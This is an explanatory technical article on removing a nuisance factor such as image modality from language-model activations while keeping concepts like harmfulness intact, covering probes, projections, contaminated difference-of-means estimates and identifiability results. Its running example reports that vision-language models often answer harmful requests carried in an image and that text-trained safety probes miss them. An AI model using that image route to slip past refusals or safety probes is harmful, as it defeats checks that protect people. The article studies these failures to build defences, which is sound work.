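# When a nuisance factor can be removed from a model's activations without damaging other concepts

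## Activations, directions and what removing a factor means

Removing a nuisance factor, which much of the literature calls concept erasure, means editing a neural network's internal state so that one property of the input no longer has an effect while the others still do. The property might be a job applicant's gender, the microphone used for a voice recording, or whether a request arrived as a picture or as text. Engineers do this to make a classifier fairer or more robust. Researchers also do it to test whether a model relies on the property. A network stores all these properties in the same numbers, so an edit aimed at one can easily change another.

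In AI safety, for example, developers usually build a vision-language model, which takes images along with text, on top of a language model that already refuses harmful requests. The resulting model will probably refuse a written request for instructions to make a bomb, but it may well answer if the request is for "this product" and comes with a photograph of a bomb. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) collected requests with images and made a text-only version of each by replacing the image with a caption. They then examined the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, two small open models from 2023. A simple classifier, trained on the models' internal states for text requests, distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy on new text. Its accuracy on the image versions was about 60%, mostly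 because it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones safe. Can one remove the "image" part of the internal state and leave the "harmful" part where the classifier can still detect it?

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (pieces of words or, for a picture, pieces of the image) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has produced a list of numbers for every token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In the models discussed here, it contains several thousand numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of the prompt because the model computes the start of its reply from that position.

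A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. Probes are usually linear. For example, a linear probe for harmful requests multiplies the activation x by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and classifies the request as harmful if w·x + b is positive. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary with the requests it classifies as harmful on one side. Good accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

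A direction is a vector along which activations move as a concept varies. The simplest way to find one for harmfulness is to average the activations of many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones, a method called the difference of means. Topic, length and phrasing cancel out if they vary alike in both groups; otherwise they end up in the direction too. People often confuse a direction v with a probe's weights w, which describe how the probe measures activations rather than how activations move. Adding v to an activation changes the probe's score by w·v, so a probe whose weights are perpendicular to v does not respond to the factor v represents.

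All this is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. A stronger version, the linear subspace hypothesis, holds that everything a model encodes about a concept lies within a few directions. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this stronger version on language models' next-word predictions in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. In GPT-2 large, deleting a single direction removed about 78% of the information about whether the next verb should be singular or plural, and left the other information about the next word intact. The average across all the concepts and models they tested was 64%. They could not tell whether the remaining information was there because they had chosen the direction imperfectly or because the model encodes the concept non-linearly. The hypothesis is therefore only a good working approximation.

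When a model represents a factor linearly, geometric operations on the activations can remove it. Centering subtracts each group's average activation from the activations of its members, so that groups such as image inputs and text inputs end up centered on the same point. Orthogonal projection removes the component of an activation x along a direction. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, projection replaces x with x − (x·v)v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

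Neither operation can restore a signal that is missing from the activations, and this may be part of the trouble with images. If an image added the same vector to every activation, a probe trained afresh on image inputs would do as well as the text probe does on text, because a constant shift only moves the boundary. Zou and colleagues trained such probes and got only about 65%, so some of the harmfulness signal in these models seems to be weak or scrambled as well as displaced. The gap in behaviour persists in newer models. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.3% safe responses when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image, and finds that the model gives little attention to the risky parts of the picture. The displacement also doesn't always point towards "safe". *Harnessing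 Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) reports that even harmless images tend to push activations towards refusal in the newer models it examines.

### Origins

Speech engineers used projection to remove nuisance factors before researchers working on text did. A speaker-verification system has to decide whether a recording comes from a given person, but the telephone line also affects the recording. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, traces the remedy, nuisance attribute projection, to *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* by Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004). The method estimates the few directions in which recordings of the same person differ and projects them out. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, by Karam and Campbell (2009), reports an early case of damage.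 Their system described each recording by only 300 numbers, and deleting 50 or 100 dimensions from so small a space worked poorly. A penalty that discouraged the classifier from relying on those dimensions worked better. Projection is still in use. The system in *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026) compares the same speakers in different languages and deletes 30 of 256 dimensions to remove the effect of language. Researchers working on text arrived at the same operation while studying gender bias. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, carry markers of gender, and argued that such concepts occupy linear subspaces. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), traces the later methods, including those used on language models. Iterative nullspace projection (2020)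 trains a probe, projects out what the probe relied on, and repeats until no linear probe works. An adversarial variant followed in 2022, and LEACE, a closed-form method that changes the activations as little as possible, followed in 2023.

### What "removed" can mean

These methods are described in similar terms but don't always have the same aim. Someone who claims to have removed a factor may mean that no predictor can recover it, that a frozen readout no longer responds to it, or that the model's behaviour no longer depends on it.

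Whether a factor can be recovered from activations depends on the kind of classifier used. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses the term guardedness for the state in which no classifier from a chosen family predicts the factor better than a constant guess. The paper proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, and under the usual convex losses, variation around that average score cannot lower the expected loss. The classifier therefore does no better than if every activation were at the shared average, where it could only make a constant guess. A more flexible classifier can still succeed. For example, if image activations have the same average as text activations but twice the spread, it can use distance from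 that average to predict the modality.

Full erasure can also be too strict a requirement. Guerner and colleagues construct a toy language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The model stores the verb on one axis and its number on the other. Deleting the number axis is clearly the right edit, but the number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing all information about number would require deleting the verb axis too, and nothing would be left.

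A frozen readout is any later computation that nobody retrains after the edit, such as the text-trained safety probe of the opening example. The more modest aim here is for the readout to give the same result whether or not the factor is present. For a linear readout, cancelling the component of the shift along its weight vector is enough. Zou and colleagues do roughly this. They subtract only the component of the image shift that lies along the safety direction and deliberately leave the rest, because the model needs it to describe the picture. Any competent probe could therefore still detect the image. Linear guardedness makes a fixed linear probe's average score equal across the groups, but the share of inputs above the probe's threshold can still differ if one group is more spread out.

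Removing a factor from activations may not remove its effect on the model's behaviour. The rest of the network is also a frozen readout, but it is non-linear, and it receives activations from token positions that the edit may not have changed. A later layer can reintroduce the factor from those positions. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. A model may also hold information about a factor that it never uses, in which case its behaviour is independent of the factor even before any edit.

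So behaviour needs its own test. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) reports one on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 63 harmful prompts selected because the model refused them all as plain text. With an image attached, the model refused only 16% of them. Subtracting the average image direction at one middle layer restored refusals only partly, to 62%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left them at 16%, so the recovery came from that particular direction and not just from disturbing the model.

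The right aim depends on the use. An employer who must not let gender influence a hiring model has reason to want gender to be unrecoverable from the activations, since someone will train a new classifier on whatever is left. Making the presence of an image unrecoverable would be self-defeating, because a vision-language model is of little use if it cannot detect that it has been given an image.

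### What "no damage" can mean

The claim that protected concepts survive is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a new probe trained on the edited activations still finds the concept, that readouts fixed before the edit still work, or that the model behaves as before and keeps all its capabilities. The first can hold while the second fails, as a simple drawing on squared paper can show.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. A harmless text request is at (0, 0) and a harmful one is at (2, 0), so harm moves a request two units to the right. Attaching an image moves a request two units left and one unit up. A fixed probe, fitted on text, flags any request whose horizontal coordinate exceeds 1. It classifies both text requests correctly but misses the harmful image request, which is at (0, 1). The table gives the positions before and after three possible edits.

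| Request | Before | Orthogonal projection | Oblique projection | Only the leftward shift undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Text, harmful | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Image, harmless | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Image, harmful | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |

Orthogonal projection deletes the image direction completely. The text and image versions of each request land on the same point, so no predictor can recover the modality, and a retrained probe separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. But the harmful requests now lie at 0.4 on the horizontal axis, well short of the old threshold, so the fixed probe flags nothing, not even the harmful text request it flagged before. The fixed probe's output no longer depends on the image, but only because it is now the same for every request.

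An oblique projection deletes the same direction but moves the points along it onto a different line, here the horizontal axis, and the fixed probe then gets all four requests right. The two projections have the same kernel (the directions they delete) but different ranges (the subspaces where their outputs lie). Undoing only the leftward part of the shift also corrects the fixed probe's errors, though the vertical coordinate still reveals every image.

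Holstege and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever two projections have the same kernel. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either projection, but with a frozen last layer the predictions usually differ. Retrained probes therefore cannot be used to distinguish the harmless edit in the table from the harmful one, however much data they are trained on. This matters because papers on erasure often report accuracy after retraining, but retraining a large language model after each edit is seldom practical.

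Removing a factor can damage a frozen readout without changing how it ranks examples. After the orthogonal projection, the horizontal coordinate is still higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones (0.4 against 0), so a measure that depends only on ranking, such as AUC, would not show the damage. Something similar happens in practice even when no factor has been removed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC on successor models whose safety direction had turned by up to 35 degrees, but a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. A good AUC is therefore not enough for a probe used to raise an alarm, which also needs a threshold that holds.

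An edit can harm a model's capabilities even when it changes exactly the directions its designer intended. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes two attempts to remove a factor from speech recognisers. Krishnan and colleagues erased gender from the final layers with little loss of accuracy. Parekh projected out part of an accent subspace to try to serve speakers more equally, but the recogniser made more errors overall and the gap between accents widened. This happened because the accent directions also carried information that the recogniser needed to identify words.

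## Choosing the comparison that defines the nuisance

A developer who wants to remove the effect of images from a model's activations has to estimate that effect, usually as the difference between the mean activations on inputs with images and on inputs without. The edit therefore removes whatever differed between those two groups, which may not be the effect of images.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it (entailment). On contradiction items, they answered "contradiction" when they were right and nearly always "entailment" when they were wrong. The difference in activations between successes and failures therefore mostly represented a preference for one answer word, though it could easily be mistaken for better reasoning. Principal component analysis, which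 finds the direction of greatest variation, gave a vector with the same problem, and steering with it cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

### How the protected concept gets into the estimate

Suppose that harmfulness and modality each move an activation along a direction of their own:

x = c·a + m·b + noise

Here c is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, m is 1 if the request comes with an image and 0 if it is text, and the noise averages to zero. The average text activation is a times the share of texts that are harmful. The average image activation is b plus a times the share of images that are harmful. Subtracting the first from the second gives

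difference of means = b + (harmful share of images − harmful share of texts)·a

The term in a is contamination. If 50% of the texts and 20% of the images are harmful, the estimate is b − 0.3a. Subtracting this from an image's activation removes b, as intended, but also adds 0.3a, which moves every image towards "harmful".

Projecting out the same estimate causes different damage. Suppose a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The estimate then has squared length 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, and projecting it out removes 0.09/1.09, or about 8%, of a's squared length. It also doesn't fully remove b, which becomes 0.08b + 0.28a, so the presence of an image now registers as a small amount of harm.

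The table shows the position of each kind of request along a for this mild skew and for a severe one, where 90% of the texts and 10% of the images are harmful.

| Request | Before | Mild skew, subtracted from images | Mild skew, projected out | Severe skew, subtracted from images | Severe skew, projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text, harmful | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.61 |
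| Image, harmless | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Image, harmful | 1 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 1.10 |

A fixed probe with its threshold at 0.5 still works under the mild skew, but with less margin. Under the severe skew, subtraction makes it flag every harmless image, and projection leaves harmless images and harmful texts very close together.

The contamination does not depend on the two effects simply adding up. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a general version for fairness problems, using nothing but the rule for combining averages. In the terms used here, with p the harmful share of images, the difference of means is the sum of

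- p times the image–text difference among harmful requests,
- 1 − p times the image–text difference among harmless requests,
- the gap in harmful shares times the difference between harmful and harmless texts.

If images shift the activations of harmful requests differently from those of harmless ones, no single b describes both shifts, and the estimate blends the two according to the mix of requests.

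The effect occurs in real models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors (directions added to activations to make a model express a concept) for ten concepts, then recomputed them with about 90% of the examples drawn from one cluster of topics. The vectors from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means an identical direction. Their steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction, computed from topic labels, raised the score to 0.583.

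Training a probe instead of subtracting averages does not avoid this problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give it 100% accuracy. This happens when the correlated features help with the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the probe's margin. In their experiments, as the correlation grew, iterative nullspace projection removed more of the features needed for the main task, until the main classifier was guessing at random.

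### Four relations between nuisance and protected concept

A 30-point gap contaminates the estimate in the same way whatever its cause, but the cause determines how much a better estimate can help.

If harmful requests are equally common among texts and images, both in the data and in use, then harmfulness and modality are independent and the difference of means is b alone. There is then no statistical obstacle to removing modality completely while keeping all the information about harmfulness. An edit can still do damage for a geometric reason, if a and b are not perpendicular.

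The nuisance and another concept may also be independent in use but correlated in the sample, perhaps because the developer took the texts from a benchmark of harmful prompts and the images from a general photo collection. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, genre predicts rating in the dataset. The developer can still remove the nuisance completely without damaging the other concept if they correct the estimate for the correlation. A drop in accuracy on a test set with the same correlation would not be evidence of damage, since some of the earlier accuracy came from that correlation.

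A shared cause is harder to deal with. Suppose that people trying to get round a safety filter tend to send images. Their intention influences both the modality and the harmfulness of what they send, so the two will stay correlated as long as these people keep favoring images. Removal can cancel the image's own effect on the activation, but harmfulness will still predict modality. The same problem arises inside language models. In the toy language of Guerner and colleagues, the preceding text determines both the verb and its grammatical number, so 0.88 bits of information about number remain in the verb after the correct edit. They therefore changed the measurement. To break the link, they combine the number component from one context with the remaining components from another, then measure how much information about number is left.

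Finally, the nuisance may partly determine the protected concept. In Veitch and colleagues' example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful, so sentiment affects helpfulness through the text itself. Similarly, a request to explain how to make "this product" is harmful only because of the attached photograph. If the developer defines the nuisance as everything that changes when someone attaches the picture, the nuisance includes the harm. The developer has to narrow the target to the effect of modality with the meaning held fixed, and can remove only that effect. Data can't determine where one ends and the other begins, so Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst's judgement of the particular use.

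They also show that the right statistical test depends on the causal structure. A critic's rating shapes the words of a film review, so if a model predicts the rating without using genre, its predictions should be unrelated to genre among films with the same rating. Helpfulness votes are cast after a review is written. If the type of product influences both the review's sentiment and its votes, a model that predicts votes without using sentiment should make predictions that are unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard information without any benefit. A harmful intention shapes the wording of a request, so testing within each label is probably the better fit for safety.

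### What complete erasure costs under dependence

When harmfulness and modality are dependent in the world, knowing whether a request is harmful gives evidence about its modality. In the example where 50% of texts and 20% of images are harmful, with equal numbers of each, the best guess from harmfulness alone is "text" for harmful requests and "image" for harmless ones. This guess is right 65% of the time, so an edit that leaves harmfulness fully readable cannot reduce the best accuracy for predicting modality to 50%.

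In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated the minimum loss. If the edited activations contain no trace of modality, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of texts as of images. Suppose 50% of the texts and 20% of the images are harmful requests, and the classifier flags 35% of each. At least 15% of the texts are then harmful requests that it misses, and at least 15% of the images are harmless requests that it flags. Changing the flag rate can shift errors between texts and images, but the two error rates always add up to at least the 30-point gap in harmful requests, so at least one of them is 15% or more.

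*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds the total information that can survive. Call the original activation X, the factor A and the edited activation Z. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

If the edited activation Z reveals nothing about the nuisance factor A, it can retain at most H(X | A) bits about the original activation X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes finitely many possible activations, none of which occurs in both groups. Under that assumption X determines A, and the smallest possible loss is H(A), which is at most one bit for a two-valued factor such as modality. This loss is small for a vector of several thousand numbers, but whether a request is harmful is also at most one bit, and the bound doesn't guarantee that Z retains it. If erasure is only partial and Z must retain u bits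 about X, the least possible leakage about A lies between max(0, u − H(X | A)) and u·I(A; X)/H(X). Not every dataset allows an edit that reaches the lower limit.

A developer can require activations to match across modalities overall, or to match separately among harmful requests and among harmless ones. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the share of harmful requests differs between modalities, activations that match in both senses contain no information about harmfulness. In their formula, matching overall makes the total difference zero, and matching within each label makes the first two terms zero. The remaining term, the gap in harmful shares times the harmfulness signal, must then be zero, which means the signal is zero because the shares differ.

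Approximate matching leaves room for a useful detector, at a price. For a yes-or-no detector, they show that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ (ε + ρ) / gap

where ε is the difference between the two groups' flag rates and ρ is the larger of the differences in their true and false positive rates. With a gap of 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones needs ε + ρ to be at least 0.24. When they tested existing methods for learning fair features on two income datasets and one on reoffending, most results fell well short of the bound. Current methods therefore lose more than they have to.

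When the dependence is real, it makes sense to match the two groups within each label. In the example, subtracting b alone does this. The groups' averages still differ by 0.3a, the true difference in how harmful they are, and modality can still be guessed correctly 65% of the time.

### Better comparisons

The most direct way to remove the contamination is to discard examples until both groups have the same harmful share. Reweighting equalizes the shares without discarding any examples. Each example gets the weight P(c)·P(m)/P(c, m), which is the frequency its combination of c and m would have if the two were independent, divided by the actual frequency of that combination. In the example, harmful texts get a weight of 0.7, harmless texts 1.3, harmful images 1.75 and harmless images about 0.81, and the weighted share of harmful requests is 35% in both groups. Harmful images are the smallest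 group and get the largest weight, so any peculiarity in them has more influence on the result. If the data contain no harmful images, reweighting cannot help.

Both methods correct only for concepts that somebody has labelled. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, with a strip of coloured noise at the top of the image that was correlated with the answer. On test data without the correlation, the classifier trained on the skewed data got 72% overall and 38% in its worst group. Training on balanced data raised these to 88% and 84%, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the classifier's internal representation. When they added another correlated mark, a green cross on the left or right, without balancing for it, worst-group accuracy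 was 56%. When the colour depended on the digit and the nuisance together, worst-group accuracy was zero even with balanced data. A difference of means has the same weakness as these trained classifiers. If the images in a balanced set are mostly screenshots and the texts are mostly questions, the estimate will include that difference too.

With paired inputs, the developer doesn't have to list every concept. The developer takes two versions of a request that differ only in the nuisance, subtracts one activation from the other, and averages the differences over many pairs. Anything the two versions share cancels out, whether or not it has been labelled. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if every pair differs by the same vector, the average difference recovers that vector exactly, while several more elaborate estimators often don't. Pairs also have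 an advantage in principle over balanced samples, which allow only statistical tests of independence. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), passing such a test implies nothing about how much a model would respond if someone changed the factor.

It is difficult to make the versions differ in only one thing, and a single pair never does. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over varied pairs dilutes the accidental differences, and they first scale each difference to the same length so that a few large ones cannot dominate. Templates also help. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef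 is sad", and for images it edits one scene in two ways. Even a simple edit can introduce an unintended difference. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet" and avoids "is not a star", because negation has a direction of its own. High probe accuracy does not show that the pairs are well designed, since a probe will separate the two halves of a badly designed set just as well, so *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) relies on people to rate whether its pairs express the intended contrast.

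Image-text pairs are especially hard to match because a caption states what the image only implies. A photograph may show pipes, wire and a clock on a bench, while its caption reads "a home-made bomb". Both are labelled "harmful", but the caption expresses the harm more strongly. If c is 1 for the captions and 0.6 for the photographs, the difference within pairs is b − 0.4a, which is worse contamination than in the unpaired example. The length of the text also matters. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) reports a similar effect in brain research, where image features seemed to improve a text-based prediction of brain activity more when the text was a single caption than when it was a long narrative. Joining four captions to match the narrative's length of about 41 words reversed the result.

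Using a neutral input, such as a blank grey picture, avoids the problem of matching content because the input has none. The developer runs each text request with and without the picture and averages the difference in activations. The text is the same in both runs, so its harmfulness cancels out. But a blank picture is an unusual input, and the shift it causes may be smaller than a photograph's or point in a different direction. The picture may also affect the protected concept. In the newer models that D'Incà and colleagues examined, even harmless images pushed activations towards refusal.

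Any single reference also adds its own peculiarities to the estimate, so Xenos and colleagues measure each concept from the average of all their concept classes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar fallback for when no matched inputs exist: subtracting the average of the whole dataset. If the dataset contains only texts and images, this gives a shorter vector in the same contaminated direction, because the overall average lies on the line between the two group averages.

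### Sampling noise, layers and token positions

Even a perfectly matched comparison gives only an estimate. Each coordinate of an average has some sampling error, and in a space of several thousand dimensions the errors add up. A common check is to split the data in half at random, estimate the direction separately in each half, and compute the cosine similarity between the two. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the value to expect. Let n be the number of examples per group, d the number of dimensions, and ρ the distance between the group averages divided by the spread of a single coordinate within a group. Then

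expected split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

The term 4/κ is the squared length of the noise in each half's estimate divided by the squared length of the true difference. Varshney compared 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1,536-dimensional activations, and found ρ between 33 and 61 depending on the layer. The split-half cosines were 0.98 to 0.99, and the formula predicted them to within 0.001.

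That is a strong contrast between very different sets of prompts, and the directions of subtler factors will be estimated less reliably. With a tenth of the largest separation and the same amount of data, the expected split-half cosine is only 0.61. The estimate from all the data is better than either half. Its cosine with the true direction can be estimated with the Spearman–Brown correction, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies to brain recordings. The correction converts a split-half value r into √(2r/(1 + r)), which here gives 0.87. Projecting out that estimate would leave about 24% of the nuisance's squared length in place. Noise spread evenly across all directions does less harm to protected concepts, because a random vector in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular one. But real sampling error is largest along the directions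 in which activations vary most, and topic may well be among them.

The split-half cosine is also the right ceiling when comparing two estimated directions, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses it that way. If the split halves for each direction agree at only 0.6, a cosine of 0.6 between the two directions is no sign of a difference. Even a cosine of 0.96 can indicate a difference if the split halves agree more closely than that. Varshney compared the refusal direction in the Qwen model with the one in a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight and got 0.965. Split halves within the compressed model agreed at 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the compression had rotated the direction.

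The layer and token position are also part of the comparison. Contrastive activation addition, a standard method summarised in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), takes activations at one layer and at the last token. Xenos and colleagues average over all the prompt's tokens. Either may work for text alone, but an image often adds hundreds of tokens, so an average over the whole prompt would mostly compare image tokens with text tokens. Both versions of a request can end in the same words, so that their last tokens match. The choice of layer also changes the signal. In Varshney's measurements, ρ nearly doubled between layers 12 and 16. *Geometric Evolution Maps* takes its direction from a layer by which the direction has stopped rotating, and repeating the estimate at neighbouring layers is an easy way to check this.

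An estimate of the nuisance direction can be stable and still include another concept. Suppose 50% of the texts and 20% of the images in a dataset are harmful. Both halves of the dataset will give b − 0.3a, where b is the modality direction and a is the harm direction, and with enough data the cosine between the two estimates will be close to 1. To detect this contamination, a developer needs estimates from comparisons with different flaws, such as a balanced sample, caption pairs and blank pictures. If these estimates differ by more than their split-half cosines can explain, at least one of them contains something other than the nuisance.

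## What data must vary for a nuisance to be identifiable

A hidden factor is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, apart from stated, harmless ambiguities such as the units of measurement. If modality is not identifiable from a dataset, more examples of the same kind will reduce sampling error, but no number of them will show whether a direction represents modality or a mixture of modality and harm, because both explanations would fit the data equally well.

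### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, start from an old problem in statistics, the rotation of factors in a linear Gaussian model. Suppose that harmfulness h and modality m are independent, that both follow a standard normal distribution, and that every activation is a linear combination of the two. Now define

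u = (h + m)/√2 and v = (h − m)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and every combination of h and m is also a combination of u and v, so the activations give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. A researcher who chose u and v and deleted v, believing it to be modality, would be left with u, which accounts for only half of the variance in harmfulness.

The ambiguity disappears if the factors are not Gaussian. If h and m are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, together they fill a square. Plotted on the u and v axes, the square is a diamond, so v must be zero when u is at its largest. This means u and v are no longer independent, and independent component analysis, which looks for independent factors, will find h and m.

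Independence can identify the hidden factors only if the mixing is linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, assuming independence does little to narrow down what the factors are. Given two measured quantities x₁ and x₂, one can replace x₂ with its percentile among all cases that have the same x₁. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. One could therefore call any measured quantity a hidden factor and always find a second factor independent of it.

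*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves an impossibility result for neural networks that try to give each factor its own coordinate. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. One can build such a function by transforming each factor to make it Gaussian, rotating the result, and then reversing the first transformation. For any process that generates the data from z, another process generates the same data from f(z), so a method given only the data can't determine whether z or f(z) contains the true factors.

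"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports results from more than 12,000 models, trained with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and tuning settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the paper found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Real data may have extra structure that makes it possible to separate the factors without labels, but researchers would have to state what that structure is.

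A developer who wants to remove the effect of images is in a better position because they know which inputs contain one. But these labels don't separate the effect of an image from the effects of whatever else differs between inputs with and without images, so those other differences contaminate the difference of means. The information needed to separate them has to come from how the data vary.

### Pairs that share their content

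The best-known positive result uses paired inputs. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden factors into content c, which is always the same in both members of a pair, and style s, which may change. Content may influence style, so the two need not be independent. They assume that

- a smooth, invertible function f produces each input from its content and style, so no information is lost;
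- every combination of content and style can occur, though some may be rarer than others;
- content is exactly the same in both members of every pair;
- every style variable changes in some pairs, and small changes in any direction are possible.

They then train an encoder g, a network that turns an input x into as many numbers as there are content variables. For pairs x and x̃, it minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

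The first term penalises any disagreement between the two members of a pair. The second rewards entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. Without the second term, the encoder could minimise the loss by giving every input the same output. By the theorem, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so its output contains all the information about content and nothing else about the input.

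The proof has three steps. First, some encoder achieves both goals by ignoring style and spreading the content evenly over the output range, so every encoder at the minimum must also give both members of each pair the same output and spread its outputs evenly. Second, if such an encoder's output changed with some style variable, smoothness means it would change throughout a small region. Pairs that differ within that region occur with positive probability, and their members would get different outputs, which contradicts the first step. Third, an encoder that merged different contents could not spread its outputs evenly over the range, so h must be invertible.

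The theorem assumes continuous factors, and modality has only two values. Even so, if every request occurs in both modalities and the encoder gives both versions the same output, that output cannot depend on modality.

More importantly, the pairs determine what counts as content. If photographs are always less explicit than their captions, explicitness counts as style, and the encoder discards it. If harm changed whenever modality did, harm would count as style too. Conversely, if both members of every pair are in English, language counts as content because it never changes within a pair, even if the developer considers it a nuisance.

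The theorem also doesn't identify style. An invertible network has other outputs besides the content ones, but these only need to supply whatever else is required to reconstruct the input. If c is harm and s is modality, the other outputs could encode s, but they could also encode s + c. A developer can safely keep the content outputs, but removing what the other outputs measure, on the assumption that it is only modality, may remove harm as well.

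Von Kügelgen and colleagues used simulations to test how closely trained encoders approach this ideal. With five content and five style variables, the encoder's output explained between 98% and 100% of the variance in content. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. The theorem allows this, because style can then be partly predicted from content. In a third setting, the variables were correlated within each group, but content and style were independent. The output should then have explained none of the variance in style, but it explained 37%, so the encoder had probably kept some style information. Encoders with too few output dimensions lost some content, and those with too many used the extra dimensions to encode style.

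Their experiments with rendered objects suggest that good pairs are hard to make by editing finished inputs. When they changed the colour settings inside the rendering program, a linear classifier could read the type of object perfectly from the encoder's output. When they distorted the colours of the finished pictures instead, the classifier's score fell to 0.42. The distortions introduced colour variation that the program never produces, and the encoder seems to have relied on other things the two versions shared. Rotating a finished picture moved the object as well as turning it. A developer who converts a written request into a photograph is also editing a finished input, and can't set its modality directly.

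### Why the encoder is not a direction to subtract

Even with a perfect encoder, a developer would not know which vector to subtract from a vision-language model's activations. The encoder is a new network, and its output is in a format that the model's later layers have never received. To use it, the developer would have to retrain those layers or build a decoder that turns content back into a text-like activation.

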